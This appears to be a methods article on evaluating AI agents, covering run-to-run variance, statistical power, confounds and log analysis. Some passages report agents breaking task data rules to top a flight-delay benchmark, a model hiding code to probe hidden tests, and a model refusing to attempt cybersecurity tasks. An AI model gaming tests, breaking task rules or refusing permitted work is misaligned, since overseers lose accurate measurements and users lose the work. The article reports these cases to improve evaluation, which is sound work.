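| Number of combinations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Half of the 32 combinations passed in some of their five runs and failed in others. Podivilov and colleagues describe these unstable combinations as a small set, which seems inconsistent with their own table. The true number of unstable combinations is probably higher, because one that passes 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of passing all five runs.

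The index varied so little partly because it averages many results. If the combinations vary independently, these counts imply that the pass rate has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points between runs. Because the pass rate is one of six components, it adds only about 1 point to the standard deviation of the index. A developer can reasonably use the index to compare versions of an agent, but not to predict whether the agent will complete a particular task the next time.

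The row of counts takes up little space, and any team that repeats a benchmark can print one. Readers can use it to calculate the average pass rate (72.5 percent), pass@5 (31 of 32, or 97 percent) and pass^5 (15 of 32, or 47 percent), as well as the values for smaller k. They couldn't calculate pass@5 or pass^5 from the average alone. Raising 0.725 to the fifth power gives a pass^5 of 20 percent, less than half the observed figure, because the combinations aren't equally hard.

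Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a single success rate hides exactly this difference. Suppose two agents each succeed 90 percent of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, so its owner can learn to give those tasks to a person. The other fails at random, and its owner has to check everything. To distinguish them, Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

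(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the agent's success rate on a task. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on the task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half of the time. Over many runs, the first agent would score 1 and the second, if it fails equally often on every task, 0.64. The counts from *AgentLens* give 0.59.

The measure should be reported with the success rate, since an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. It also depends on the number of runs. With one run per task, every agent scores 1, because p̂ can only be 0 or 1. With five runs, a task the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing scores 0.2 on average. High accuracy also guarantees a high score, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time overall can't score below 0.81, however randomly it fails.

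Fifteen models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, were each run five times on every task of GAIA and of a customer-service benchmark. Consistency was modest even for the newest models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Larger models may have more ways to approach a task, which would make their runs differ more. The agents' compute use also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, so a report that gives an average cost should also show its spread.

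The experiment used one scaffold per benchmark, and another scaffold could change the results. Consistency can also differ between tasks for the same agents. Wiedmann and colleagues measured consistency by whether a run did clearly better than a trivial answer. They found 0.86 over all their scientific tasks but 0.73 for one of them, estimating redshifts in astronomy.

Partial credit can hide failures in a similar way. The best model in *SaaS-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9 percent of the available points but fully completed only 3.8 percent of the tasks. In one run of the expense claim, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 and still failed the task, in part because it dated a bill one day early. Such failures are likely on long tasks. An agent that passes each of 12 checks with probability 0.95, independently, passes all of them only 54 percent of the time. A report that uses partial credit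 should also give the number of runs that completed the whole task.

How much of this matters depends on how the agent will be used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable for running a process alone.

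## How many runs a comparison needs

Ten runs are often enough to describe an agent, but they rarely show that it is better than another, because both agents' results vary by chance and the difference between them is usually small compared with that variation.

### From a gap to a number of runs

Suppose a team runs two agents n times each on the same benchmark, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of σ across runs. Each agent's mean score then has a variance of σ²/n. The variance of the difference between the two means is the sum of their variances, 2σ²/n, so the difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

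The team will usually call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because equally good agents differ by that much only 5 percent of the time. Now suppose one agent really is better, by an amount Δ. If Δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short of the threshold half of the time. To detect the gap 80 percent of the time, a common standard for the power of an experiment, Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

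Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

With d for the gap in standard deviations, or Δ/σ, this becomes

runs per agent = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a gap of one standard deviation between two agents takes about 16 runs of each, and detecting a gap of half a standard deviation takes about 63. Checking one agent against a fixed target takes a quarter as many runs in total, about 7.8/d² for a gap of d standard deviations, because the target doesn't vary and needs no runs.

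In a small experiment, the worse agent can also score higher. With one run of each agent, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. The chance that the worse agent scores higher is therefore the share of a standard normal distribution that lies beyond d/√2. With n runs of each, it is the share beyond d√(n/2).

| Gap in standard deviations (d) | Runs per agent for 80% power | Wrong agent ahead, one run each | Wrong agent ahead, three runs each |
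|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 251 | 43% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 36% | 27% |
| 1 | 16 | 24% | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 1% |

These figures hold if scores are roughly normal and the team already knows their standard deviation. A team that estimates the standard deviation from the same runs needs one or two more runs per agent.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point gain about 36. They used a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which was typical of their agents. At the frontier-model prices in *EarlyEval*, comparing two agents would cost about $13,000 to $17,000 for a 2-point gain and $51,000 to $67,000 for a 1-point gain.

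Few published comparisons use nearly this many runs. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 171 results from nine papers on methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, skills or memory. The proposed method led its closest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results included a variance estimate. From their own repeated runs, Zeng and colleagues calculated that detecting a lead of that size takes about 5 runs per method on the steadiest of four benchmarks and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Each run has to repeat the whole improvement process, because the process produces a different agent every time. When each of four methods is run once on Terminal-Bench, the best method comes first only 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess.

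### One task, 584 runs

Benchmark scores average over many tasks, but a company often wants an agent for one job. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied that case with their flight-delay task. The agent started with a working program that had an AUC of 0.7148. It could try up to 40 changes, checking each against a labelled file of 100,000 flights from 2006. The final score came from a million other 2006 flights that no agent saw. With so many flights, the scoring itself added an error of only about 0.0005.

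Three studies totaled 584 runs. The first tested six scaffolds on several hosted models, with three runs per combination and 116 runs in all. On four of the six complete sets, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds' averages was about as large as the gap between a single agent's best and worst runs, so six equally good scaffolds would have produced similar results.

The second study ran three of the scaffolds (pi, Hermes and OpenCode) 52 times each on each of two models, for 312 runs. These are the six agents whose means spanned 0.0095, less than their typical standard deviation of 0.0107. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then compared pairs of agents that used the same model, using every possible draw of three runs from each agent. The weaker agent had the higher average in 28 to 44 percent of the draws, depending on the pair. The normal formula gives the same range when it uses each agent's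 own standard deviation.

The third study ran the three scaffolds another 156 times on GLM-5.3, a larger version of one of the two models, GLM-5.3 Flash. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average. That gain was more than seven standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be luck. It was still smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0104 for the smaller model, which makes d about 0.88. The formula then predicts that one run of each model will favour the smaller one 27 percent of the time. In the data, this happened 28 percent of the time, and the formula also works for each scaffold:

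| Scaffold | Gain from the larger model | d | Predicted reversals | Observed reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.0152 | 1.46 | 15% | 15% |
| Hermes | 0.0067 | 0.64 | 32% | 33% |
| OpenCode | 0.0055 | 0.53 | 35% | 35% |

Detecting the upgrade takes about 21 runs per model. Telling two scaffolds apart on the same model takes more. For the pair with the widest gap, it takes 39 runs per scaffold on GLM-5.3 and 113 on GLM-5.3 Flash. These counts may be too low, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked the widest gaps after seeing the data, and gaps picked that way tend to be larger than the true ones. But a single run was enough to show that an agent could improve the program it started with. The average improvement was 2.7 standard deviations, and in the second study every run that followed the rules beat the starting program.

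### The highest scores broke the rules

Ten of the 312 runs in the second study, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules about data. Five added the labelled 2006 file to their training data, although the rules allowed it only for checking. These five scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. The other five calculated statistics from the batch of flights they were predicting, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. None of the ten saw the hidden flights, and the first five may well have produced better programs.

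Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found these runs by checking every delivered program, not only those with suspicious scores. They used one automated trace to check whether labels from the 2006 file reached the training step, and another to find statistics calculated from the batch. They reviewed every hit and published each verdict with its reason. Seven hits across the second and third studies turned out to be allowed, one of them on a judgement call. They would have missed any violation that neither trace was designed to find.

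Including the ten runs barely changes the spread between the six means, which becomes 0.0098. But it raises the typical standard deviation to 0.0133. A team that used that figure to plan its next experiment would do about 50 percent more runs than it needed.

The rule-breaking runs matter most when a team keeps only its best result. Four of the five runs that trained on the 2006 labels came from one agent, Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash. A team that ran this agent three times and kept the highest score would have chosen a program trained on those labels about 21 percent of the time. Teams should therefore reject rule-breaking runs before comparing scores. Preventing the violation is better still, for instance by keeping the labels on a server that returns only a score.

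### With three runs of each agent

Many teams can run each agent only about three times. If they have to estimate the standard deviation from those runs, they can reliably detect only gaps of at least about three standard deviations. Most real comparisons will be inconclusive, but the runs can still be useful.

Often a team just wants one good program and doesn't need to know which agent is better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what happens if a team runs an agent three times, discards any run that broke the rules and keeps the program that does best on the labelled file. The median score on the hidden flights was 0.0081 higher than with a single run (95 percent interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), and with ten runs it was 0.0136 higher. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad results. Going from one run to three raised the 5th percentile from 0.7220 to 0.7355, but the 95th only from 0.7587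 to 0.7641.

A finished program stays good even if the agent wrote it by luck, whereas a prompt that won by luck loses its advantage on the next run. Three runs can therefore be enough to choose a program even when they are far too few to rank the agents that wrote the programs. Three runs of a smaller model can also cost less than one run of a larger model and produce a program that scores about as well. The best of three programs from the smaller GLM model had a median score of 0.7473, compared with 0.7482 for a single program from the larger one. At list prices, the three runs cost about $2 and the single run about $9.

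But the advantage may not hold for flights from another year. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on a million flights from 2007, the average improvement over the starting program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of the 446 programs that followed the rules did worse than the starting program. The benefit of keeping the best of three fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. The larger model's lead fell to 0.0027, so detecting it would take about 82 runs per model instead of 21. They did not test why the gains shrank. The hidden flights used for the original scores came from the same year as the labelled file, so those scores could not measure whether an improvement would carry over to another year.

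If the team does have to compare agents, and both attempted the same tasks, it should compare them task by task. Suppose two agents have these average scores, out of 100, on five tasks:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Agent B | 84 | 66 | 42 | 26 | 2 | 44 |
| Difference | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Treating the scores as two unrelated groups gives a difference of 6 with a standard error of 20, because the tasks vary so much in difficulty. The five per-task differences have a standard deviation of only 2, so their mean has a standard error of 2/√5, or 0.9, and a 95 percent interval of 3.5 to 8.5.

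Real agents' scores are rarely this strongly correlated across tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with a correlation of 0.5. Pairing then halves the variance, although the paper puts the reduction at a third because of an arithmetic slip. Pairing requires no extra runs, as long as both agents get the same files, tools and time limits. It removes the effect of differences in task difficulty but not the variation between runs, so it doesn't help with a single task like the flight delays.

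In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak followed up the lead of 0.054 from single runs by running both configurations three times on each of the five tasks, averaging the repeats and comparing the averages task by task. The lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95 percent interval of −0.0005 to 0.0074. The task that had contributed an advantage of 0.300 now showed no difference.

For pass/fail results with one run per task, only the tasks that exactly one agent solved help show which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) uses this method, the sign test, to compare coding agents. If three tasks favour agent A and none favour B, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. If all the tasks favour the same agent, it takes six to bring the p-value below 0.05.

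A continuous score can reduce the number of runs a team needs, provided it measures something the team cares about, because a pass or fail doesn't show how close the result was. If two agents' mean scores differ by half a standard deviation and the pass mark lies halfway between them, about 60 percent of the better agent's runs will pass, and about 40 percent of the other's. Detecting the difference takes about 63 runs of each agent if the team compares scores, but about 95 if it compares pass rates.

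If the result remains unclear, the report should call the comparison undecided. It could say, for example, "Agent A averaged 31.0 percent and agent B 29.5 percent over three runs each. Runs of the same agent typically vary by 1.5 points. This experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more, so it does not show which agent is better." *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* describes such results as "no difference was detected" and notes that none of its experiments was large enough to show that two agents are equal.

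Such results are common even on full benchmarks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results using only some of each benchmark's tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, 27 percent of comparisons were still unresolved with 95 percent of the tasks. On AppWorld, another benchmark, 15 percent of the tasks were enough to meet the paper's targets.

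A significant result from three runs can also overstate the true gap. If the true gap is one standard deviation, the observed gap has to be at least 1.6 standard deviations to be significant, even when the team knows the standard deviation in advance. Any significant result in the right direction will therefore overstate the gap by at least 60 percent. Jarmak advises teams to write down, before they start, the smallest difference that would change their decision. If they can't afford enough runs to detect it, they can narrow the claim or save the money.

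### More tasks or more repeats

A common objection to all this repetition is that a fixed budget is better spent on new tasks. The mathematics supports it. If a team runs an agent K times on each of N independent tasks, the variance of its average score is

variance between tasks / N + variance between runs / (N × K)

The first term depends only on the number of tasks, and the second only on the total number of runs, N × K. For a fixed total, the variance is therefore lowest when every run uses a new task. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves this for an evaluation that rewrites coding tasks into many equivalent variants and runs the agent once on each.

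Adding questions can help much more than repeating them. In another example by Miller, two models answer 198 questions once each. The paper's figures repeat the error from the pairing example, so the figures here are corrected. The smallest gap the experiment can detect is 12.9 points, or 6.8 points with ten answers per question. More repeats could never bring it below about 5.7 points, because the 198 questions are only a sample. Asking 1,980 questions once each would take as many answers as the ten repeats and lower it to 4.1 points.

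*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, runs each agent once on each of 32 tasks. Comparing agents task by task distinguished the two agents in 64 of the 120 possible pairs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly led every agent that did not use a Claude model. The paper cautions against ranking agents by differences of a few points between single runs.

The objection therefore holds for claims about the average over many tasks, if new tasks are available and cheap. It doesn't apply to a team that needs an agent for one job. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could not have used a hundred other tasks to measure how much the flight-delay programs vary.

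New tasks also cost money to write and check. According to *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), the best number of runs per task is

√((variance between runs / variance between tasks) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run))

If the variance between runs of the same task is twice the variance between tasks, and a new task costs eight times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is √(2 × 8), or 4.

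On an existing benchmark, a team that has used every task can collect more data only by repeating tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that repeats are often worthwhile because, when two models answer the same questions, the variation between repeated answers is usually larger than the variation that remains between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models has to differ by 11 points for a significant result if their answers are not paired by question. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged repeats reduces it to between 2 and 4.

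In one of Wang's examples, which compares two versions of a model during training on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the standard error from single runs. At that ratio, running a tenth as many tasks ten times each, instead of every task once, would widen the interval by only about 11 percent. The two versions started from the same model, however, and agents that differ more will probably disagree about more tasks. Repeats also can't show whether a result would hold on other tasks. Wang imagines one model that always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another that always gets 52. A different 100 questions could easily reverse their order, even though repeating the first 100 would never change the scores.

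Adding tasks also doesn't correct for bias in the grading. If a language model grades the results and gives one agent higher scores because of its style, it will do so on new tasks too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only more judges reduce this error.

With one run per task, a team also can't tell how much its results would vary if it repeated the runs. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose that a team run every task once, then repeat a random subset that it chose before seeing any results. If the two runs of a task nearly always agree, the team can justify a narrower interval for the average over those tasks. They tested this method on 880 coding problems, repeating a quarter of them. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than if they had spread the same number of runs at random over the planned repeats.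 The median reduction in width was 30.6 percent.

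## Naming the confounds

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they can't remove a difference that is present in every run. If a team tests a new model in a new scaffold and the old model in the old scaffold, even a hundred runs of each won't show whether the model or the scaffold caused the result. The scaffold is a confound, something that varied together with the supposed cause and could explain the result instead.

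Many papers deal with confounds in a general limitations paragraph, such as "Our results may depend on the choice of model, scaffold and prompts, and may not generalise to other settings." That is true of every agent experiment, so readers can't learn from it which factor is likely to matter in this one, or whether that factor would make the result look better or worse.

### Two rejected papers

One result can have many explanations, as a study by Kirgis and colleagues shows. In the study, which comes from CRUX, the project behind the App Store experiment, they gave agents the questions of two unpublished papers. One question was whether a language model's personality can be described as a position in a space of traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data loses accuracy because the data have shifted.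 The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw.

David Africa, an author of the original personality paper, called the methods in the agent's version "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, an author of the other paper, gave the agent's version the lower of the two marks. Nguyen used the phrase "proof by example" to describe how that agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal exists.

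The agents may have been bad at open-ended research, but other factors could also explain the result. The scaffold crashed repeatedly, and the agents had six days for questions on which the original authors had spent months. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

### The five parts of a named confound

A named confound states what the confound is, how it could have produced the result, which way it pushes, what the logs show about it, and which further run would remove it. A bad description of the crashes would be: "The scaffold had some reliability problems, which may have affected the results." A good one would be:

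> "OpenClaw mishandled the signatures that Anthropic attaches to the model's reasoning, which crashed the session. We restarted it 14 times in the data-shift run and five times in the personality run. Each restart erased the agent's accumulated context, possibly including its reasons for rejecting ideas. Losing those reasons would make the papers worse and could explain part of the failure. The data-shift run got the lower mark, but the two runs also had different questions and reviewers. Repeating the data-shift question in a scaffold without this bug would remove the confound."

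Kirgis and colleagues report the number of restarts and the lost context. They doubt the restarts mattered, because the two runs had very different numbers of restarts but produced papers of similar quality. That argument is weak with only two runs, especially since the run with more restarts scored lower.

The most useful thing to report about a confound is often the direction in which it would shift the result. Kirgis and colleagues also gave both agents an extra 24 hours and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. This help should have improved the papers, so it can't explain why the reviewers rejected them. In the App Store experiment, by contrast, human help made the reported success more likely, so readers needed an exact account of it.

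### Ten confounds in agent experiments

| Confound | What to look for in the logs | Run that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Human help | Every human message and what the agent did next | The same task without the help |
| Scaffold changed along with the model | Versions and settings of both | Each model in each scaffold |
| Silent change in a hosted model | Date, version and settings of each run | The earlier condition again, now |
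| Unequal budgets | Time, tokens and money used | Both agents with the same limits |
| Answers online or in the training data | Searches and pages opened | A new, unpublished question |
| Notes from earlier sessions | Files read at the start | A start without the notes |
| Instructions that reveal the hypothesis | The full prompt | A neutral prompt |
| Awareness of the test | Remarks about an evaluation | The same task with no mention of a test |
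| Grader errors | Each grade beside the output | No new run: a second grader for the same outputs |
| Task difficulty | Results for each task | Both agents on the same tasks |

The scaffold can have a very large effect on results. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected cases where only the scaffold changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, a difference of 9.5 points. The six leading models in the standard scaffold were all within 4.9 points of one another. They argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model, but they limit this claim to models of similar ability, which differ little by definition.

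The effect also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds, where 1 means full agreement. The estimate was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The second estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.577). If a claim is about the model, the paper recommends testing the model in several scaffolds. If the claim is about one complete agent, the scaffold is part of what the team is testing, so it isn't a confound.

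A hosted agent can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made Claude Code worse for some users. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added a prompt line limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words. A team that ran its baseline in February and its new method in mid-March, both with default settings, would have compared high effort with medium. The changes didn't affect teams that called the model directly through Anthropic's API. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, so an outside team could easily have missed them.

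Budgets can differ even when the official limits are equal. In PostTrainBench, agents train small models within a time limit. According to a leaderboard note quoted by Kirgis and colleagues, the GPT-5.5 agent received a prompt to continue whenever it stopped early. If the other agents got no such prompts, the GPT-5.5 agent had an advantage.

An agent with web access may find the answer instead of working it out. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes search agents that found pages containing the test question and its answer. The log shows which pages the agent opened but not what the model remembers from training, which is why the role of training data in Carlini's C compiler remained in dispute. Kirgis and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing papers that were not yet public.

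The notes in the data-shift run may have misled the agent. It rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never changed course again, although it had 110 hours left. After each crash, the new session started from the project files. If those files described the six approaches as dead ends, every new session began with that conclusion, and the agent would look more stubborn than it was. Restarting it from the same data without the notes would test this.

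The same study shows how instructions can reveal what a team expects. In pilot runs, agents committed to an approach too early, so for the main runs the team required 48 hours of exploration before writing, unless a subagent judged that the agent had done enough. This should have made early commitment rarer, but the personality agent still settled on a method after five hours. The instruction therefore can't explain the early commitment, though it could have explained patient exploration if the team had found that instead.

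Kirgis and colleagues also told the agents that reviewers would judge their papers by a conference's criteria. They argue that capable models would probably recognise a test anyway, and that telling the agents let them describe the task precisely. This is reasonable for a test of ability, but it could explain why they found no significant reward hacking (here, misrepresenting results to get a better score). An agent that expects experts to check its work may be more honest than usual.

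Grading is harder when an agent cheats. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. Counting such runs as successes gives a higher score than counting them as failures, so a report should give both scores.

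Task difficulty makes it hard to compare the two CRUX studies. Kirgis and colleagues contrast their result with the App Store experiment and suggest that agents handle engineering better than open-ended research. But the App Store experiment required only a simple app, while the papers had to be good enough for a leading conference. A hard engineering task and an easy research question might have given the reverse result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses a statistical model that separates an agent's ability from each task's difficulty, but fitting such a model takes far more than two or three tasks.

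### Testing a cause with a few runs

The simplest test is to change one thing and keep everything else the same. Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the Claude Code prompt to measure each line's effect, and found that the new length limit lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 percent.

Changing one thing at a time can fail to reveal a confound when each of two faults hides the effect of fixing the other. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examines a benchmark whose scaffold made the important decisions, so a script with no language model scored as well as the best models. The grader also checked the form of the output rather than its correctness. Repairing the grader alone left all the models tied. Replacing the scaffold alone let the models behave differently, but the old grader scored the differences wrongly. A team that tried each repair separately could have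 concluded that neither mattered.

The solution is to test every combination. Suppose the old model scores 40 in the old scaffold and 46 in the new one, while the new model scores 42 and 54. A team that compared only the old model in the old scaffold with the new model in the new scaffold would credit the new model with 14 points. In fact, the model adds 2 points in the old scaffold and 8 in the new one. The 6-point difference between those gains combines four noisy scores. If each score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 3, so even here the team would need to repeat the runs.

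A team with only one case to study, such as a single long project, has the same problem as a doctor who wants to know whether a drug helps one particular patient. In an N-of-1 trial, the patient alternates between the treatment and a comparison, usually several times. *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015* (Shamseer, Sampson and colleagues, 2015) cites a trial in which a woman with migraine took a plant extract and a placebo for two weeks each, then both again in reverse order. Neither she nor the experimenters knew which one she was taking. She had 1.5 attacks a week on the extract and 3.0 on the placebo.

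A single switch from B to A is much weaker evidence. Tate, Perdices and colleagues (2016), in *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*, point out that it doesn't control for other events or for changes that would have happened anyway. For example, a team that gave its Claude Code agent a new tool on 7 April, the day Anthropic restored the higher default effort, might have credited the tool with an improvement that came from the higher effort. Switching the tool off and on again would probably have exposed the mistake.

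The order of the sessions also matters. Suppose a tool has no effect, but the project gets harder and the agent's score falls by 2 points each session. Over four sessions, the losses relative to the first are 0, 2, 4 and 6 points. If the tool is on in the first and third sessions (A-B-A-B), the average loss is 2 points with the tool and 4 without it, so the tool appears to help. In the order A-B-B-A, both averages are 3. This order cancels only a steady trend, so a team that can run more sessions should also randomize the order within each pair.

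A few pairs still give only limited evidence. Shamseer and colleagues cite a trial of oxygen for breathless patients that counted a result as positive only if the patient did better on oxygen in all three pairs, and by a sufficient margin in at least two. A useless treatment would do better in all three pairs by chance one time in eight.

N-of-1 trials work best for stable conditions and for treatments whose effects start and stop quickly, according to *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015 Statement* (Vohra, Shamseer and colleagues, 2015). An effect that lasts into the next period, called carryover, biases the comparison. Waiting between periods lets a drug wear off, but it doesn't remove an agent's notes. If a review tool prompts an agent to write "run the tests before every commit" in its memory file, the agent may keep doing so after the team switches the tool off,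 which would make the tool seem less useful than it is.

A team can often return an agent to its starting state, which it can't do with a patient. Restoring the same files, memory and conversation before each run removes any carryover through them. In a long project, the team can copy everything at session 10 and continue one copy with the tool and one without. Restoring the starting state doesn't undo changes outside the copy, such as emails already sent or an update to the hosted model. Alternating the conditions is therefore still worthwhile, because it makes an update less likely to affect only one of them.

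For changes that can't be reversed, Tate and colleagues describe a multiple-baseline design, in which researchers introduce the change at different times in different cases. A team could add a tool to one project at session 5, to a second at session 10 and to a third at session 15. If each project improves just after it gets the tool, a single outside event is unlikely to explain the improvements.

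CENT 2015 and SCRIBE 2016 are reporting guidelines for such designs, in medicine and the behavioural sciences respectively. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current guideline for randomised trials, recommends using existing extensions such as CENT until new versions appear. For agent studies, the most useful items in CENT are the planned and completed order of conditions, how the team chose that order, and how it dealt with carryover and changes over time. Medical researchers often leave these out. In a review of 100 reports that Shamseer and colleagues describe, 91 percent did not say whether anyone had assessed carryover, and 97 percent did not say whether anyone had assessed changes over time.

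### What the second agent ruled out

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift question, they changed both the model and the scaffold, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the second paper had been good, nobody could have known which change caused the improvement. But it also fell short, with experiments that were again too small, so the run shows that an agent can fail at this question without OpenClaw's crashes and without Opus 4.8.

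| Possible explanation | What changed in the Codex run | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's crashes | A scaffold without that bug | Yes, as the only cause, for this question |
| A weakness of Opus 4.8 | A different model | Yes, as the only cause, for this question |
| Stopping with money left | A loop restarted the agent if it stopped early | Partly: it ran out of money instead |
| Shared instructions | Almost nothing | No |
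| An unsuitable question | Nothing | No |
| Reviewers who knew the author was an AI | No blind review | No |

The third row weakens the first two. The Codex agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Kirgis and colleagues say that this partly explains its small experiments, and that they put less work into this scaffold than into OpenClaw. So the two agents may have failed for partly different reasons. The instructions may also have contributed, because they required a paper and didn't let the agent report that it had no good result. The expert reviews in the appendix cover only the two OpenClaw papers, so the comparison with the Codex paper relies mostly on the team's own reading.

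Kirgis and colleagues discuss their study's potential biases separately from its limitations. This is good practice because a team can test many limitations with another run, but its expectations can influence how it designs and interprets every run. They disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They also admit they may have noticed failures in the logs more readily when they expected them.

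The team surveyed twelve coauthors before sharing any results. Seven predicted that a failure would come mainly from a lack of creativity and judgment, which is close to what the study concluded. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but the agents resolved all but one of their technical problems. The coauthors still disagree about whether to call the main failure a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to let go of an idea. Experts with different expectations could read the same logs, and the team has invited critics to collaborate on further studies.

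### How many to list

A long list of confounds can be as unhelpful as a vague paragraph. Nguyen praised the agent's data-shift paper for stating every limitation, "sometimes overstating" them, but gave it the lowest possible mark. Africa found the personality paper so hedged that it was hard to see what the agent had done. The agents' AI reviewers found many of the flaws the experts considered most serious but mixed them with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

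A confound belongs in the main text if it could change the wording of the main claim. A small study will usually have three to five of these, and the other confounds can go in an appendix. The confound that could explain most of the result should come first. Confounds that would have made the result less likely can share a sentence, since they only strengthen the result.

Suppose a new model leads an old one by 5 points on a coding benchmark, but the team also used a new scaffold, looser memory limits and a slightly different prompt. Published results give a rough idea of how much each change could matter. The scaffold made a difference of 9.5 points for Opus 4.5, memory limits made a difference of 6 points in Anthropic's tests, and one prompt line lowered a score by 3 percent. The team should therefore list the scaffold first and the prompt last. But it may not need the list, because it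 can remove all three confounds by running the old model again with the new scaffold, limits and prompt.

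## Checking the claim against the raw logs

An experiment with many runs and no serious confounds can still produce a score that gives a false picture of what the agent did. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had nine models attempt 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text and enter it with a submit tool. The pass rates showed no sign of a problem, but when the team plotted the lengths of the 6,390 logs, it found that about 30 percent of one model's logs were roughly 800 messages long. In those logs, 95 percent of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually entered with the submit tool. The model had refused to try in at least 30 percent of its attempts, so those failures were not evidence that it lacked the skill.

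### What to record

A team can make such a check only if it recorded enough during the run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the record into inputs, execution and outputs, and include the grading among the outputs. In practice, a team should keep the following:

| What to record | What could go unnoticed without it |
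|---|---|
| Everything the agent received: task, system prompt, tool descriptions, memory files | A rule that the agent broke, or one that it never saw |
| Every action and its full result, including error messages | A missing tool that made the task impossible |
| The final output and the final state of the environment | A file that the agent reported saving but did not save |
| The grader's input, instructions and decision | A correct answer marked wrong |
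| Versions and settings of the model, scaffold, tools and task | A change of model halfway through the experiment |
| Time, tokens and money used | A run that ended because its budget ran out |
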